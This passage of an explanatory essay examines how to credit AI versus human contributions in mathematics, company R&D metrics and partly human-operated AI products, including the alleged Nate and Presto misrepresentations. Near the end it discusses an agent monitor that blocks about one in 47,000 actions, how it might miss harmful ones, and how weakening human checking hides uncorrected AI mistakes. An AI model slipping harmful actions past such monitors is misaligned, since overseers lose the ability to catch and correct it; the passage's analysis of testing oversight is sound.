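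These results support a claim about engineering but count against one about research. A report that recorded only whether the code ran and the experiments finished would have missed this difference. However, there were only two case studies, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer strictly. Reviewers who did not know which result came from an AI would provide stronger evidence.

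### Describing a paper part by part

Many papers now combine human and AI work so closely that one label for the whole paper would be misleading. Tian and Narayanan propose a way to report this in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They would describe the AI's role in each substantial component, such as a lemma, a reduction (a step that turns one problem into a simpler one) or a construction. If a long exchange has made the contributions impossible to separate, they would describe the roles of the people and the AI in the paper as a whole, and point out any decisive contribution that still stands out.

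They advise against dividing credit by percentage, because counting hours, words, proof steps or original ideas could produce very different shares. A short lemma, for example, would add few words to a proof but may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. The contributions may also depend on each other, as in the laboratory that needed both the model and the technician.

Their scheme rates five aspects of the work separately:

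| Aspect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: posing the problem | A person posed it | AI refined it | AI originated it | |
| S: finding the solution | Brief prompting | Extended exchange with researchers | Automated search or agents | |
| A: checking the reasoning | No complete check | Authors or collaborators | Independent expert | Formal proof |
| N: checking computations | None needed | Ordinary numerical evidence | Rigorous certificate | Certificate repeated independently or formally checked |
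| T: writing for people | AI-led | AI draft revised by authors | Human-led | |

The S and T numbers should not be added up, because a higher S means more automation while a higher T means more human work. Tian and Narayanan also stress that the scheme describes how people and AI produced a result and does not divide the intellectual credit.

AI and human roles differed between the two parts of a paper on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy message. AI systems produced the proof for one bit, with high-level direction and feedback from the authors. In the extension to several bits, the authors chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. The two parts need separate descriptions because calling the whole paper AI-generated or human-led would be wrong about one of them.

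Separate ratings also show where a proof is weakest. In another project, agents worked out how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. The computations came with rigorous certificates, but the author wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan treat the result as provisional because certified calculations can't support a theorem unless someone has checked the argument connecting them to it.

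They applied the scheme to 24 results, and people had posed the problem in every case. For 11 of the results, the public record did not show how the AI had taken part in finding the solution, and for five more they had to infer it. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to a roughly ten-year-old conjecture, but its users did not disclose whether this took one prompt or a long conversation. The sample is illustrative, so these proportions may not hold for other papers, but it shows that the information needed to judge autonomy can be missing even when authors openly acknowledge using AI.

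### Records that outsiders could check

Each kind of human contribution leaves different evidence:

| Human contribution | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A list of all the problems tried, fixed before the first run |
| Framing it | The exact prompt, next to the published wording of the problem |
| Giving hints | The complete transcript |
| Selecting outputs | Every attempt, including failures, and the rule for choosing among them |
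| Correcting | The raw output, next to the published version |
| Verifying | The names of the people who checked each part, or a formal proof |
| Recognising that it is new | A record of the literature search, and a second search by an independent expert |

DeepMind's First Proof entry meets most of these conditions. Other people chose and worded the questions. DeepMind released its prompts and raw outputs and emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline. An outsider still has to trust that the files are complete. The Erdős study adds a nearly complete count of failures. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with an approximate number of attempts but too little detail about how the model worked.

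A Lean proof can support a claim that a theorem is true, but it does not show who found the argument. An interaction card is a useful guide to a transcript but a poor substitute for it, because its writers chose what to include. The same applies to the A or C ratings researchers give their own work.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should assess a specific version of the whole workflow, including its tools, computing, human interventions and reviews. It distinguishes three ways to reproduce a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Rerunning the process matters most for a claim of autonomy, because a transcript shows that the model succeeded once, while twenty runs with the same prompt would show whether it usually does.

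Rerunning the prompt behind a discovery requires access to the original model, which may be internal or already retired. A newer model won't do, because its training data may include the published proof. Companies could keep the version that made the discovery and let outside mathematicians run it under supervision, without releasing it to the public. The mathematicians could then remove the hints from the original prompt and compare the results, which the discovery alone doesn't allow.

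## Company records and AI products run partly by people

A company that uses or sells AI can record thousands of tasks a day. Because these records come from real work, they are often closer to ordinary use than an experiment is. However, the tasks aren't randomly assigned, the software changes while people are using it, and the company usually decides what to count. Any figure from these records reflects the model, the harness and the workforce together, so crediting it to the model requires knowing what the workforce did.

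### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one.

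| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
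| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

In ordinary speech, the person who leads a project decides its purpose. At level 4, a human does that and can also change the direction or reject the result. The 26% therefore supports an interaction-level claim that Claude can complete most of such a task when an Anthropic employee requests, supervises and approves the work. The figure doesn't measure how often the supervisors stepped in or how much would have gone wrong if they hadn't.

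Levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a rater counts a task as led by Claude if the supervisor corrects it no more than twice. If every task needs three corrections, Claude leads 0% of them, while a slightly better model that needs two leads 100%. The rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that people were delegating more, but it doesn't measure how much less work they did.

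Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Claude models did the rating. A researcher who talks a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch may leave no record, so the method could miss some human work. Claude may also rate other Claude models' work too high or too low. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". An outside team could test the index by rating a random sample of the same tasks and interviewing the people who worked on them.

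Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its systems and data to check measures like this one. METR has already assessed a related question in detail, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this looked like enough to cross Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

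Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

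### Whose lines of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depends on which code the company counts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote that share of merged code on a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was around 50%. Anthropic's leaders have since estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, much of which never gets merged. The company considers its 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generated some of the remaining 20%.

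Even a perfect count of lines would leave out the work of choosing what to build, writing the instructions and reviewing the code. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out that a database keeps failing because two programs write to it at once. She asks Claude to make one program wait for the other, and Claude writes 40 lines. Claude gets credit for all 40 lines, and the count doesn't include her diagnosis.

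The count can also give Claude too little credit, because correcting one setting may add hardly any lines. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

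Some of the code is for work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Those fixes are useful, and they raise Claude's share of the code without replacing anyone's work. A company would therefore be making a serious mistake if it took the 80% as the share of its engineers it could do without.

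Measures of output have similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, much as it limited releases on GitHub. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

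### An intern with supervisors

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both "well-defined" and "under human direction" describe human contributions. Someone has to turn a vague question into a task with a clear goal before the system can start.

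People also helped after the work started. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A task counts once in this figure, whether a person answered one small question or redirected the agent ten times.

The figure covers only successful tasks, so readers can't work out from it alone how often agents would succeed without help. Suppose agents complete 60 of 100 tasks and people intervene in 33 of those 60. The agents finished 27 tasks without help, but they might have finished some of the other 33 anyway. If no intervention caused a task to fail, the agents would have completed between 27 and 60 tasks by themselves. OpenAI would have to withhold help on a random selection of tasks to narrow that range.

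An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If agents tend to do worse on tasks whose results are hard to judge, leaving these out makes the success rate look too high.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This ratio reflects how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that available computing power had grown too.

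OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Output volume is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. Planning could look negligible even if agents did all of it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

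### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure some of that judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, gave Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

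Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first test can compare models with each other, but comparing them with people would require a random sample of all the decisions in a session.

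In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A reliable score is a large contribution because it lets agents try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Many research questions have no such score. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

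### Products with people behind them

A company that sells automation has a financial reason to leave people out of the description. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app was supposed to complete purchases on other companies' websites. Prosecutors allege that he told investors it did this with AI, without human intervention except in unusual cases, and claimed automation rates above 90%. They say the true rate was effectively zero because contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. An indictment does not prove these allegations.

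Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In a January 2025 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had failed to disclose that the units it had installed ran for a time on another company's speech recognition. After Presto introduced its own technology, it claimed to have eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

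Investors care whether software or a person takes an order, though customers may not as long as the order is right. Software can serve twice as many restaurants at little extra cost, while a company that relies on people has to hire more of them. The claim "Presto Voice takes orders accurately" could therefore be true of the whole service and still mislead someone deciding what the business is worth.

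### Advice and remote control

Some AI products use people to assist the software rather than replace it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in a 2024 company post that its cars can contact a remote worker about a confusing situation, such as which lanes are closed. The software uses the answer as extra information and remains in control of the driving. Under the information test, the worker deserves some credit for getting the car past the closure, but not for the driving before it.

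Continuous remote control is different because a person perceives the scene, decides what to do and directs the movements. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid home robot, and tells buyers they can book a 1X staff member to guide it through chores it doesn't know. If an operator steers NEO's arms while it loads a dishwasher, the result is good evidence of what its hands and motors can do, but very weak evidence that its AI can do the chore.

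The amount of advice can look large or small depending on the unit. In 2023, The New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, another driverless taxi company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Both figures can describe the same fleet. A car that averages 10 miles an hour and needs help every four miles needs it every 24 minutes. If each session lasts 43 seconds, the car receives help 3% of the time.

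Four numbers would make claims about such products much easier to check:

| Number | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Interventions per task, and how long they last | It separates a brief answer from continuous control |
| The share started by the software and by people | Software that asks for help has recognised a problem. If a person has to step in unasked, the person recognised it |
| What happens when nobody is available | A car may stop safely, block the road or continue and make a mistake |
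| Success without interventions | It measures what the software can do unaided |

The third number can matter even when help is rarely needed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. There were so many requests at once that the answers came late, which added to the congestion. An average from an ordinary week could not have predicted this delay, because it arose when many cars needed the same few people at the same time.

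### Why interventions can fall

Companies often present a falling intervention rate as progress. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often over the past year. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

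A better model could cause such a trend, but so could a change in the tasks. Suppose people intervene in 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the overall rate is 35%. If the company moves to 90% easy tasks, the rate falls to 15%, even though the software hasn't improved. The rate can also rise when the model improves, because people trust it with harder work.

Anthropic's employees choose what to delegate to Claude, so its success rate depends partly on their choices. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that they often gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. Anthropic reports success rates separately for four levels of difficulty, which removes much of this effect, but the tasks within a level can still change. The company acknowledges that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term.

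The intervention rate may also fall because people check less, which would look like an improvement even though more mistakes go uncorrected. The rate is roughly the share of tasks that need correcting multiplied by the share of those problems that someone notices. If 20% of tasks need correcting and people notice 90% of the problems, they intervene in 18% of tasks. If they grow more trusting and notice only half, they intervene in 10%, and the share of tasks with an uncorrected mistake rises from 2% to 10%.

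An AI agent may work longer without a pause because the model has improved or because people use it differently. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code sessions nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have set longer tasks or become more willing to let Claude continue.

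Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempted anything harmful or that the monitor often missed it when they did. Anthropic could test the monitor by planting harmful actions among the real ones and counting how many it blocks.

A company can test whether people are still catching mistakes by having experts review a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. If mistakes in that sample stay rare while interventions fall, people are probably not just checking less. Giving each new model the same set of tasks, without human help, would show whether the model itself had improved.
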